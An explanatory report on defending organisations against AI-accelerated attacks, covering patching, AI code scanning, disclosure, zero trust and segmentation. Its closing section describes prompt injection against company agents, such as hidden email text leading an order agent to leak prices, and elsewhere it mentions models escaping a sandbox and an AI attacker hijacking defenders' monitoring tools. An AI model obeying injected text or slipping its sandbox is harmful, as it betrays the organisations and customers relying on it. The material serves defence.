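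Hacktron gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to one isolated wiki server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could run code on a local copy but failed against the server itself after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step. The test covered only one target, but the result may help explain why criminals with free models didn't take over websites in large numbers.

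Firewalls were easier targets because every firewall running the same software version has the same build of PHP. On 23 and 24 October, a group took over 25 Palo Alto Networks systems, some of them belonging to an organisation linked to the US government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. Researchers at the security company Dream suspect the group was working for the Chinese state. The attackers had unpacked the firewall software, mapped the memory of nine versions and combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw called Fragnesia, so a break-in took under 15 minutes. They also used the models DeepSeek and Kimi. Unit 42 confirmed the findings. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont also knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell against the same make of firewall.

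On 21 October, CISA urged everyone to patch, but it did not add the flaws to KEV until 26 October, with a deadline of 29 October. A team that waited for the listing would have started patching after the firewall attacks. A team that held every new open-source release in a cool-down store for a week would have installed the fix on 28 October. Under the 24-hour rule, a website's owner would have finished patching on 22 October.

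By mid-November, more than half of the about 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). On 19 November PHP published its next round of updates, and the newest version alone fixed 18 CVEs and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Teams that hadn't finished installing the first fix now had another set of critical updates to install.

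### Attacks before the patch, and systems without one

Unit 42 argues that better patching will not be enough, because attackers will find and exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Unit 42 is part of a company that sells other defences, but recent events support its argument. The espionage group used the VMware flaw months before Broadcom fixed it, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit a PHP flaw four days before the patch.

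Palo Alto Networks' customers had the same problem. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* reports that some versions of the company's firewall software were due to get PHP fixes only on 29 and 30 October, at least five days after the attacks. The company fixed Fragnesia, which had been public since May, on 25 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*. Customers who had already installed the PHP fix were safe from attacks that chained the two bugs.

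Attackers also get in through stolen passwords and poor configuration, which software updates don't fix. CISA gives this as its reason for concentrating the directive on the edge of the network, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). Attackers who are already inside mostly use valid logins and weak settings, which call for segmented networks and stronger authentication. But a company that takes 43 days to fix a flaw on KEV is leaving attackers a way in that it could close, so Unit 42's objection justifies adding other defences but not patching more slowly.

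When a patch is late or will never come, the team has several options:

- **Cut off access.** Palo Alto Networks told customers to allow only trusted internal addresses to reach the firewalls' management pages. Where only one dedicated machine could connect, the severity score fell from 9.2 to 5.2. The October attacks needed a management page that was open to the internet, so customers who had closed it beforehand were safe from them.
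- **Switch off the vulnerable feature.** PHP's advisory on the second flaw included a setting that turns off progress tracking for uploads, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). The firewall attackers used that feature.
- **Filter the traffic.** This can buy time, but a filter that looks for suspicious text would have missed PHP2Shell, because the exploit works by making a request fail at the wrong moment and contains no fixed text.
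- **Get a fix from someone else.** Some 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP no longer supports, as Tom's Hardware reported. OVHcloud wrote its own fixes for eight old versions, tested them, had two people review them, and installed them across its 5,000 servers. A small firm can't do this but can move its site to a host that does.
- **Take the system offline.** The manufacturer should decide in advance how it would take orders by telephone for two days.

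Each of these needs an end date and a named owner, like any other exception in the inventory. A patch or a closed connection does not remove an intruder who is already inside. PHP2Shell could expose passwords and the tokens that keep users logged in, so anyone whose server was open to the internet before the fix should replace both and look for signs of a break-in.

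## Finding flaws in one's own code with AI

Suppliers' patches don't fix code that a company wrote itself. If the food manufacturer's developers built its ordering site, only they can fix it, and they may not have looked for flaws since it went live. Anthropic advises companies to scan such code with the kind of model an attacker would use. PwC Australia gives similar advice, and NCSC New Zealand suggests using frontier models to strengthen code before deployment.

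Many companies already run static analysis tools, which search source code for patterns known to be dangerous. According to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a model can also trace a flaw from one service into another, which traditional scanners can't do, and relate the code to the business rules behind it. For example, it might find that an ordering site checks a customer's credit limit on new orders but not on edited ones. Anthropic expects a model's scan of older code to produce fewer findings than a newly installed static analysis tool, and a higher share of them to be real.

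### Deciding whether to start

The UK's NCSC has written ten questions for organisations that feel pressure to use AI to find flaws in their own code. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's warning that finding flaws can make security worse if an organisation has no process for fixing them. The people who check the findings often also install urgent patches, and a list of unfixed flaws is useful to anyone who steals it.

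The agency points out that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities got CVEs in 2025, while KEV gained about 400, around 40 of which were zero-days when attackers first used them. An organisation that still has KEV flaws should fix those first. These figures are little help in judging the risk to an ordering site, though, because a flaw in code that only one company runs rarely gets a CVE.

The table lists the subjects the NCSC raises, with conditions the manufacturer could set itself.

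| Subject | The manufacturer can start when |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It can name the loss it wants to prevent, such as a stranger reading customers' orders |
| Whether AI is the best way | It has closed its KEV flaws and run the free scanners on its code |
| Handling the findings | A developer has time set aside to fix them |
| Leaks | Nobody has left passwords in the code, and contracts allow the company to share it |
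| Sandboxing | The model works on a test copy that can't reach live systems |
| Permissions | The model has its own account, which can read the chosen code and little else |
| Data retention | The provider has stated how long it keeps the code |
| Location and law | The company knows which country's laws apply to the provider's servers |
| Where to begin | It has a list of the systems outsiders can reach |
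| People | Someone who knows the code can judge the findings |

A company with nobody to judge and fix the findings should wait before scanning its code with AI. Concerns about sending code to a provider are easier to address. The British government's pilot began with code that departments had already published, so they could share it with little extra review. A company with no public code can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

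### The first scan

Finding flaws is one of the safer security tasks to give an AI agent, because the agent can test software before it goes live and developers still make the fixes. The NCSC made this point in September, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. A first scan has six steps.

1. Choose the code. Anthropic gives priority to code that reads untrusted input, decides who may log in, or faces the internet. Old code whose authors have left is also worth scanning early. The manufacturer would start with its login page and the feature that reads customers' uploaded spreadsheets.
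2. Isolate the model. Besides a sandbox, New Zealand's NCSC recommends a service account for the scan and, ideally, a test environment. Someone should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, since Anthropic's models got into three organisations through a connection the company thought was closed.
3. Verify each finding. The best proof is an input that makes a test copy of the software misbehave. A second model can throw out the weakest reports, and then a person who knows the system checks whether something else already blocks the attack.
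4. Put confirmed findings into the queue the company uses for other flaws, each with an owner and a severity that a person has set. EPSS can't rank them, because it scores only CVEs.
5. Review the proposed fix. A frontier model can usually write one, so the developer's job is to check it. That means trying the harmful input again, running the existing tests, and looking for the same mistake elsewhere.
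6. Reserve engineers' time before the scan begins. At three hours each, 40 confirmed findings would occupy one engineer for three weeks.

### What scans have found

Some of the most useful cost figures come from the British government, which does not sell AI models. Its cyber coordination centre held weekly hackathons for a month, at which teams from nine government organisations scanned public code. They produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 a finding before staff time. If each finding took three hours to check and fix, the work would take about 1,200 hours and cost several times as much as the tokens. Departments already knew about some of the flaws and had contained them, and the government gives no false-positive rate.

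The teams chose their own methods. One put each code repository through six agents, each challenging the previous one's work, and then a person checked every line. One agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave the results as leads to a model, which looked for ways to combine several weaknesses into one attack. The UK Government concluded that how a team divides up the work matters more than which model it uses, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. A company can therefore begin with a model it already has access to.

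One of the critical flaws was in a repository for an important government service, which used GitHub Actions to run jobs automatically when something happened in the repository. GitHub restricts jobs that start when a stranger proposes a change, but this job started when anyone commented on a proposed change, so the restriction didn't apply. The job copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step executed that text. A stranger could therefore run commands on the machine running the job and perhaps steal the credentials needed to alter the repository. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. By October, two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

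The roughly 50 Project Glasswing partners report much larger numbers. In May, Anthropic announced that they had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-positive rate lower than human testers'. Outsiders can't check most of these counts until the fixes are out.

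Palo Alto Networks may have been comparing two different kinds of work when it claimed that three weeks with frontier models matched a year of manual penetration testing. Penetration testers usually attack a running system, often without seeing its code, whereas the company says the models search large codebases. It doesn't say how many flaws either found, so other companies can't use the claim to set a budget. Its security advisories are better evidence. SANS (2026) reported that in May the company published 26 CVEs, more than doubling its usual monthly number of advisories, and credited most of the findings to frontier models scanning its code. Microsoft's updates that month fixed 16 flaws, four of them critical, that its own AI scanning system had helped to find.

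Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects gives the clearest evidence of how accurate a model's findings are. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of the 1,752, they confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months into the project (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic had marked 202 of those as fixed and withdrawn 245, which made Garrity doubt the 90.6% true-positive rate. The withdrawals don't refute that rate, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes much less time than fixing a real flaw. Some of the withdrawals may also have come from the more than 1,100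 reports that Anthropic sent unchecked at maintainers' request. A company that skips checking should expect more false alarms than the 90.6% rate implies.

Severity ratings held up less well. Among ledger entries that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The experts Anthropic hired in April had agreed with the model far more often, so agreement depends a good deal on the sample and on who does the rating. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a company's staff know the same about their own systems, so they should set the severity themselves.

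In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws, and its other figures support that. Companies using its Claude Security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to rely on volunteers.

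### From one scan to VulnOps

A scan goes out of date when developers change the code or a stronger model appears. A company can build up from its first scan to VulnOps (vulnerability operations), a permanent, largely automated function that finds and fixes flaws across all its software.

The team starts by making the scan repeatable. One British department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that everyone would check every repository the same way. The company can then extend the scans from its most exposed service to the others.

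Anthropic next recommends that the release process run static analysis and an AI review on every change and block any change with a high-confidence finding. If false alarms make blocking impractical, it advises teams to keep the check and improve the tool. It also recommends automated penetration tests on the staging copy, the version developers try out before release.

Source code doesn't show how a company has set up its servers, so Anthropic suggests having an AI agent probe the company's internet-facing systems without passwords or access to the code. The agent can find forgotten machines, default passwords and exposed management pages. A model can also test whether suppliers' fixes break anything.

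Staff are the main expense. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, calls discovery "the cheap end of the pipeline". In her view, the expensive end includes checking reports, building patches that don't break anything and getting customers to install them, and nobody has funded that work for this volume. A VulnOps team therefore needs people who can change code. Managers should judge it by how many confirmed flaws it has fixed and how long each fix took, because a team judged by the number of flaws it finds will produce a long list. For the manufacturer, VulnOps might be one developer for half a day a week.

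### Preventing flaws instead of finding them

The blogger Bala Paranj thinks this approach starts too late. In *Seven Sections of 'React Faster.' Zero Sections of 'Prevent.'*, he sorts Anthropic's seven steps by when they take effect and finds that all of them come after someone has created the flaw. He wants companies to write down rules that must always hold, such as "no production database may be open to the internet", and enforce them automatically. A simple program can check that rule exactly and at almost no cost, whereas somebody has to check a model's answer. Paranj believes Anthropic leaves this out because it sells the model.

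He is right that review before release only detects mistakes. But attackers can't exploit a flaw in a program that isn't live, so if a developer catches one the day before release, the company loses only some working time.

Memory-safe languages prevent flaws, as Paranj concedes. The overlong copy in FreeBSD overwrote memory because C allowed it. In Rust or Go, the same mistake would normally have stopped the program with an error. Anthropic wants developers to justify any new code in C or C++ but doesn't ask companies to rewrite their existing code. A model can, however, translate a small module into Rust for a person to check. Paranj complains that this advice gets one bullet point among many.

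He counts removing unused systems as another way of reacting faster, but deleting code also removes flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic suggests giving a model the code and the traffic logs so it can list entry points with no callers and no recent visitors and explain what removing each would affect. The logs should cover a full year, or the manufacturer might delete a form that customers use only for Christmas orders.

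Paranj's best argument is that each finding should become a permanent rule that prevents the same kind of mistake. Anthropic's steps don't include this. New Zealand's NCSC comes closer, since it tells teams to fix root causes and whole classes of flaw. In the GitHub case, a developer could repair the one faulty job. A better fix would add a rule that rejects any job that executes text from a comment, and run it on every repository, so that nobody has to pay for a model to find that flaw again.

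UK Government guidance on secure development also tells teams to look for vulnerabilities as soon as they have an outline of the design. In Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), the NCSC's technology chief explains why faster patching is not enough and organisations also need to make better decisions about architecture.

However, rules for new code won't repair the years of old code that most companies have. Paranj predicts that each better model will lengthen the queue of findings. Mozilla's experience fits so far, since Mythos Preview found many more flaws in Firefox than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, nevertheless believes that defenders can now win "decisively", according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. His hope is reasonable if companies use scans to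 remove old flaws faster than developers add new ones, which requires the kind of prevention Paranj recommends.

### Reporting flaws to other people

Scanning one's own product usually means scanning the open-source libraries inside it, so some of the flaws found will be in code that other people maintain. Many maintainers are already overwhelmed. SANS reported that submissions to HackerOne, a company that passes outside researchers' findings to software owners, rose by 76% in March, while the share of genuine flaws stayed at 25%. For every 100 reports before the rise, there were 176 afterwards, of which 44 were genuine and somebody had to read and reject the other 132.

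The curl project and Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended their rewards for bug reports because they received so many poor AI-generated ones. Even accurate reports can be a burden. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its security mailing list "unmanageable" because people using the same tools kept reporting the same bugs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

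Before reporting a flaw to a project, a company should check that the flaw still exists in the newest version. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. The company should then look for a private contact, often listed in a file called security.txt on the project's website. In *How to report a vulnerability*, NCSC New Zealand offers help to anyone who can't reach the right person.

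Anthropic advises people to send a report only when a human has verified it and will put their name to it. The report should:

- disclose in the first line that a model found the flaw or drafted the text;
- explain the bug and its effect in plain language in the first paragraph;
- follow the code from where the input enters to where the damage happens;
- include a demonstration that the maintainer can run, or a test that fails;
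- propose a patch that the sender would accept if the project were theirs.

Suppose the manufacturer's scan finds a flaw in the library that reads customers' spreadsheets. A report containing only "Possible memory corruption in the file parser, severity critical" would leave the maintainer to do all the work. A useful report would explain that a spreadsheet with a negative row count crashes the program, include a small file that triggers the crash, name the function that fails to check the row count, and supply the missing check. Anthropic suggests that the sender first close the editor and explain the bug from memory, because anyone who can't do that doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

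By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after the patch if it comes sooner. If the maintainer declines the report, Anthropic advises the sender to accept the decision. Whether or not the maintainer accepts the report, the manufacturer can protect itself, for example by rejecting spreadsheets with a negative row count before they reach the library.

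## Limiting access and containing intruders

However well a company patches and scans, an intruder will eventually exploit a flaw it missed or log in with an employee's password. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) treats this as a certainty, and Anthropic's advice includes a corresponding step called "Design for breach". The damage depends on how much the intruder can reach, known as the blast radius. A company sets this in advance when it gives accounts their rights and lets machines connect to each other.

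A security team can't wait until an attack to limit access, because intruders move too fast. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes the year before, although the median was two days. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window. Here’s How Defenders Must Respond* (2026) reports that the fastest attacker moved from the first machine to another in 27 seconds.

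Older networks check people at the edge but do little to restrict connections between machines inside. Zero trust means checking every request, wherever on the network it comes from. Anthropic warns that the full design takes years and suggests starting with an identity-aware access proxy. This server sits in front of internal applications and checks the user and the device before passing a request on, so the applications hardly change. CISA and the UK's NCSC publish staged plans for the rest of the move to zero trust.

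### What the 89% figure shows

Unit 42 puts identity at the centre of this work because it figured in 89% of the firm's investigations. In the incident report, that figure comes from a table of the areas that attackers' activity touched. The areas overlap, with endpoints (laptops, servers and similar machines) at 61% and the network at 50%. The same report calls identity weaknesses a determining factor in over half of intrusions. In the press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), Palo Alto Networks makes the stronger claim that attackers exploited identity weaknesses in 89% of cases. A board paper about causes should use the "over half" figure.

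Attackers first got in through identity-based techniques 65% of the time. Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* splits this into social engineering such as phishing (33%), stolen or guessed credentials (21%), and misconfiguration or insiders (11%). Stronger sign-in mainly helps with the first two, but it doesn't prevent all of those cases because some attackers hijacked sessions after the victim had logged in.

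The sample of about 750 cases ends in September 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so software exploits may account for a larger share now. Unit 42 joins a case once it has become serious, so the data leave out attacks that a passkey stopped at the login page. A company can't use the figure to estimate how many breaches an identity product would prevent, but it does show that intruders commonly use somebody's account, which is reason enough to limit what each account can do.

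Unit 42 recommends adaptive, risk-based authentication, which asks for more proof when a login looks unusual. CrowdStrike recommends continuous verification that combines signals from the account, the device and the running software. Both methods depend on judging what is unusual, so they may miss an attacker who works through the victim's own laptop during office hours. They are worth adding to the controls below but can't replace them.

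### Sign-in, devices and credentials

A passkey uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The employee's device keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs only if the browser is at the address where the employee registered the passkey. A fake login page at another address therefore gets no signature. A text-message code works wherever the employee types it, so a fake page can pass it to the real site within seconds. Hardware security keys work the same way as passkeys, under an open standard called FIDO2.

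Attackers who can't get past the passkey may ask the help desk to register a new key. Some groups already use deepfakes to steal credentials, so a familiar voice on the phone should not be enough to get one. The manufacturer could require the employee to visit the office or use a second key they registered earlier.

Anthropic also wants companies to tie access to verified hardware. A security chip in each company laptop holds a key that software can't copy. The proxy checks for that key before letting anyone reach sensitive tools, so a criminal with the right password still can't reach them from his own computer.

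After login, the user's browser holds a token, a piece of data that servers accept in place of a new login. Programs often log in to each other with permanent keys or shared passwords, and Anthropic expects these to be among the first things an attacker finds when a model reads the company's code. An identity provider can instead issue these programs tokens that expire soon and give access to only one service. Expiry helps most when someone finds a credential late, for example in an old backup. An intruder who needs 27 seconds can act well before a one-hour token expires, so what the token gives access to matters more than how long it lasts. Anthropic suggests first moving the most widely shared credential into a managed store and changing it.

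Programs need identities too. With workload identities, each service proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate, and the receiving service accepts only the callers on its list. The manufacturer's order database would accept the ordering site and refuse the server that builds new software, even if that server had the right password. These checks depend on the system that issues the certificates. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a research paper on automated defence, reports that most corporate certificate systems built on Microsoft's directory software contain a misconfigured template. Its test attack uses one to give an ordinary user more privileges, create a new account and steal files. A company should check its templates before it relies on certificates.

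The last of these controls is removing standing privileges, the powerful rights an account holds all the time. Administrators work with ordinary rights, request more for a particular task, and lose them when the task ends. Palo Alto Networks describes a medical technology firm where an administrator got a poisoned copy of an administrative tool from a fake website. The administrator shared the link with a domain administrator, who had control over the whole Windows network. The domain administrator ran the tool, and the resulting ransomware disrupted manufacturing and shipping for an extended period. If that account had held only ordinary rights at the time, the tool would have started with far fewer rights.

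Few companies are close to this. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions on 99% of them, some unused for 60 days or more. Many belong to programs. In one case, attackers used valid tokens from a compromised sales platform to enter a customer's Salesforce records, and the traffic looked like routine automation. The customer then discovered nearly 100 other connected applications, many of them dormant or owned by former employees. Revoking dormant connections is cheap and can start this week. (CrowdStrike, which advises "zero standing privileges", sells a product that applies the idea to AI agents.)

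### Network routes in and out

Segmentation divides a network into zones, with firewalls between them that pass only listed connections. Most firewall rules identify machines by address, so an intruder who takes over an approved machine can use its access. In an example from *Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026), Alice, an administrator, may reach a sensitive server. Bob, another employee, may not, but he can reach Alice's computer. If Bob installs a backdoor there, his traffic to the server comes from Alice's address, and the firewall lets it through.

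The NetZone system attaches a small credential to the network traffic of each running program. The credential follows the user from machine to machine, so Bob's program on Alice's computer still has only Bob's rights. In the researchers' tests, NetZone stopped a wide range of attacks that get past existing network defences, and checking the credential added only 140 nanoseconds of delay. However, it needs programmable network switches and extra software on every machine, so most companies can't simply adopt it. They can get part of the benefit by having the server itself check the user and device.

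Outbound traffic filtering, also called egress filtering, limits where machines can connect. In the usual attack on Log4j, a Java logging library with a flaw disclosed in 2021, the attacker made a server fetch a program from the attacker's own machine. A server that could connect only to a short list of approved addresses could not fetch it. The same list blocks many remote-control channels and uploads of stolen files. The manufacturer's ordering site might need to connect only to its payment provider, its email service and an update server.

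Build servers are another good place to start. Palo Alto Networks investigated a poisoned open-source package that ran the attacker's code as soon as a developer's system installed it. If the build server can reach only the company's own package store, that code can't send the passwords it finds to the attacker.

### Friction and barriers

Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance disagree about how effective some of these controls are. Anthropic separates hard barriers from controls that merely make an attack tedious, such as extra hops between machines, rate limits, unusual port numbers and text-message codes. It considers the second kind much weaker against an attacker with unlimited patience, and calls segmentation a backstop. The alliance's briefing treats segmentation as the main limit on damage and argues that every boundary makes an attack take more effort. However, *What Claude Mythos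 Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, an article on the alliance's own website, repeats Anthropic's argument.

Every boundary raises an attacker's costs, but often by very little. AISI found that models kept getting further through its simulated attack as it gave them more tokens. At the prices in AISI's cost comparison, crossing a boundary that takes ten million extra tokens costs an attacker about $8.50 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

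The blogger diffuser writes in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* that Anthropic later reduced its argument to a test: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" He doubts that the test is always right, because tokens cost money. His objection has some merit for criminals who attack in bulk. One extra step at each of 10,000 companies would cost $85,000 with the more expensive model, and an attacker might skip the companies that require it. But the total would be about $1,200 with the cheaper model, and a spy who wants one particular company will pay for either.

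TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* offers the best historical case for making attacks harder. Criminals once stole card numbers from the tills of large American retailers such as Target and Home Depot, helped by weak network segmentation. TrustedSec credits the decline of these thefts to chip cards and to encryption that left little useful data on the tills. These measures made the thefts less profitable mainly by removing the reward. Making the criminals take more steps to reach the same card numbers would probably have achieved less.

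Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Synthetic APTs*. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while another AI model, given a 30-minute head start, defended them. The attacker imitated five state-backed hacking groups in turn, against two different defending models, for 20 runs in all. It won all ten runs on the enterprise network, which had about 20 machines, open routes and preset passwords, and took over between 2 and 12 machines. It won none on the other network, which had about 15 machines in two separately firewalled organisations. In one run there, it found working email credentials, but the firewall blocked any further use of them.

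The networks differed in more than segmentation, however, because the enterprise one also reused passwords and stored them insecurely. In the two of its five runs there where the stronger defender changed the domain's passwords early, the attacker got 2 and 3 machines, compared with 4, 6 and 8 in the other three. In eight of the ten runs on that network, the attacker also took over the defenders' own monitoring tool and used it to control machines. Security tools can run commands almost everywhere, so they should be among the first systems to get strong sign-in.

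In earlier experiments on the same networks, with no defender, an AI attacker took over the whole enterprise network in about 4 hours and the segmented one in about 48. Segmentation therefore delayed the attacker by about 44 hours, which is useful if someone is monitoring the network but not much help if nobody is, for example over a long weekend.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both a firewall that allows no connection between two zones and one that allows a connection through a single machine. The first meets Anthropic's own recommendation of "network paths that do not exist". With the second, an attacker can take over that machine and continue into the other zone.

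| Control | Barrier or friction | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message codes, unusual ports | Friction | Relays the code, scans every port |
| Passkeys | Barrier | Steals a session after login, or fools the help desk |
| Verified devices | Barrier | Puts malware on an approved laptop |
| Short-lived tokens | Barrier only after they expire | Uses the token at once |
| Workload identities | Barrier | Takes over a permitted caller or the certificate system |
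| Segmentation, no route between zones | Barrier | Exploits the firewall itself |
| Segmentation, route through a permitted machine | Friction | Takes over that machine |
| Outbound filtering | Barrier for unlisted addresses | Sends data through a listed service |
| No standing privileges | Barrier if another person must approve | Acts during an approved period |

A rate limit can stop an attacker or only slow one down, depending on how hard the password is to guess. Ten guesses an hour come to 87,600 a year, which may be enough to find a common password but is far too few to find a long random one. Barriers can also fail, as when attackers took over Palo Alto Networks firewalls in October, so an important system should have two that don't share the same software.

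Anthropic is right to put identity checks first and treat the network as a second line of defense for software that can check identities. The alliance's view fits systems that can't check who is connecting, because the network is the only place to put a barrier.

### Google's "Beyond Zero"

Even a well-run access proxy controls only who may open an application, not what they do there. Google built BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust, around that kind of control in 2014. In *Beyond Zero*, Google security specialists Valente and Zalewski (2026) propose that companies also authorise each action on each piece of data, whether a person or an AI agent requests it.

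The system prepares most of its reasoning in advance so that it can decide quickly. AI models use personnel and project records to work out who each person is and what they are working on, and they label documents by sensitivity. When a request arrives, fixed rules first set minimum restrictions that nothing can override. A reasoning engine then compares the request with the person's work and recent behaviour, and allows it, denies it or issues a challenge, such as requiring a written justification, a touch on a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. Slower analysis continues afterwards and can cut off the person's access, for instance if they open far more files than their colleagues.

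In one example, a criminal buys the stolen credentials of a contractor who develops software. Under BeyondCorp, the criminal could use them on an accepted device to open every document the contractor may see. Under Beyond Zero, the first request for a document unrelated to the contractor's work triggers a challenge, and the document's owner has to approve the request.

Valente and Zalewski present a plan but no measurements, so nobody outside Google can tell how often it stops attackers or interrupts honest staff. Some of the challenges are also much stronger than others, since a model can write a convincing justification in seconds but can't touch a security key on someone's desk. They also suggest dropping the key touch when a person shows up at the usual time and place. That would replace a physical check with a guess based on routine, and an intruder who controls the person's laptop might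 pass.

The design also needs cloud software suppliers to let customers' own systems make access decisions, which Valente and Zalewski list among the changes the industry still has to make. A smaller company can apply the principle to a few dangerous actions, such as exporting the whole customer list or changing a supplier's bank details, by requiring a touch on a security key and a colleague's approval for each.

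### One stolen password in two networks

A single stolen credential can open many systems where permissions are broad, as Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) describes. Suppose a criminal tries to break into the food manufacturer by luring one of its salespeople to a fake login page. The table traces the attack through the company as it might be now and as it would be with the controls above.

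| Step | Weak controls | Strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | The page captures her password and text code and relays both | Her passkey won't sign for the fake address, so he has to get malware onto her laptop |
| Look around | The office network connects to every server | The proxy offers him her two sales applications |
| Gain rights | A script on a shared drive contains the backup system's password, which works everywhere | The drive holds no permanent passwords, and a colleague must approve administrator rights |
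| Reach the order database | It accepts that password from any machine | It accepts only the ordering site |
| Reach the packing line | The route is open | No route exists from the office |
| Take data out | Any server can upload files anywhere | Servers can't reach his address, and a full customer export needs approval |
| Loss | All customer records and a stopped factory | The customers she can look up, until someone ends her session |

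The intruder can still do some damage in the strong network, because he can do anything the salesperson can do without approval. A company that can't make all the changes in the right-hand column should start with the backup password. Changing it and restricting it to the backup system would interrupt the first attack at its third step. This takes days, while dividing up the network can take months.

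### Industrial systems too old for these controls

The packing line may run on controllers that have no user accounts, let alone passkeys. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, says operators of critical infrastructure struggle to modernise such equipment because it runs continuously, leaves little time for testing, and often must respond within strict time limits for safety. The review also warns that AI tools that connect office and industrial systems undermine the old assumption that the two are separate.

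Obscurity has protected some of this equipment. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos is probably least able to attack industrial control systems and older embedded devices, because they differ from the software it learned from. It adds that an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Mythos Preview later succeeded on AISI's industrial range, which is another reason to expect obscurity only to slow attackers.

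Since the controllers can't check anyone, the company has to put the checks in front of them:

1. Block every connection between the office and the plant, then allow only those that someone can justify.
2. Send all remaining access through one well-maintained machine, where engineers sign in with a passkey from a verified device.
3. Give engineers separate accounts for the plant. *BlueSTAR* describes attackers on critical infrastructure who moved through the office network with valid accounts and then used more powerful credentials to reach industrial equipment. An office administrator's account should therefore have no rights in the plant.
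4. If managers need production figures, send them out through a device that physically transmits in one direction only.

Operators should be able to use the emergency stop without passing any of these checks. The plant also has to work when the sign-in system is down, so the manufacturer should keep a way to run the line from the line's own control panel and have staff practise it during a planned shutdown.

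## Securing the organisation's own AI models and agents

An AI agent works through an account, so the controls that would contain an intruder in a salesperson's account can contain an agent too. However, prompt injection may let an outsider steer an agent without stealing a password. In May 2026 six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

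### What can go wrong

Suppose the food manufacturer sets up an agent that reads customers' emails and enters their orders. Prompt injection can work against it because the model receives the company's instructions and each customer's email as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. If an email contains a line in white letters on a white background asking for every customer's prices, the agent may send them. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker can also plant the text on a web page that the agent will read later, without ever contacting the company.

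Excessive permissions make any such trick more damaging. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent approve purchases and, to save trouble, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all that access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The agent's actions look normal in the logs, so the company is slow to notice. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", because someone with few rights gets a trusted party to act for them.

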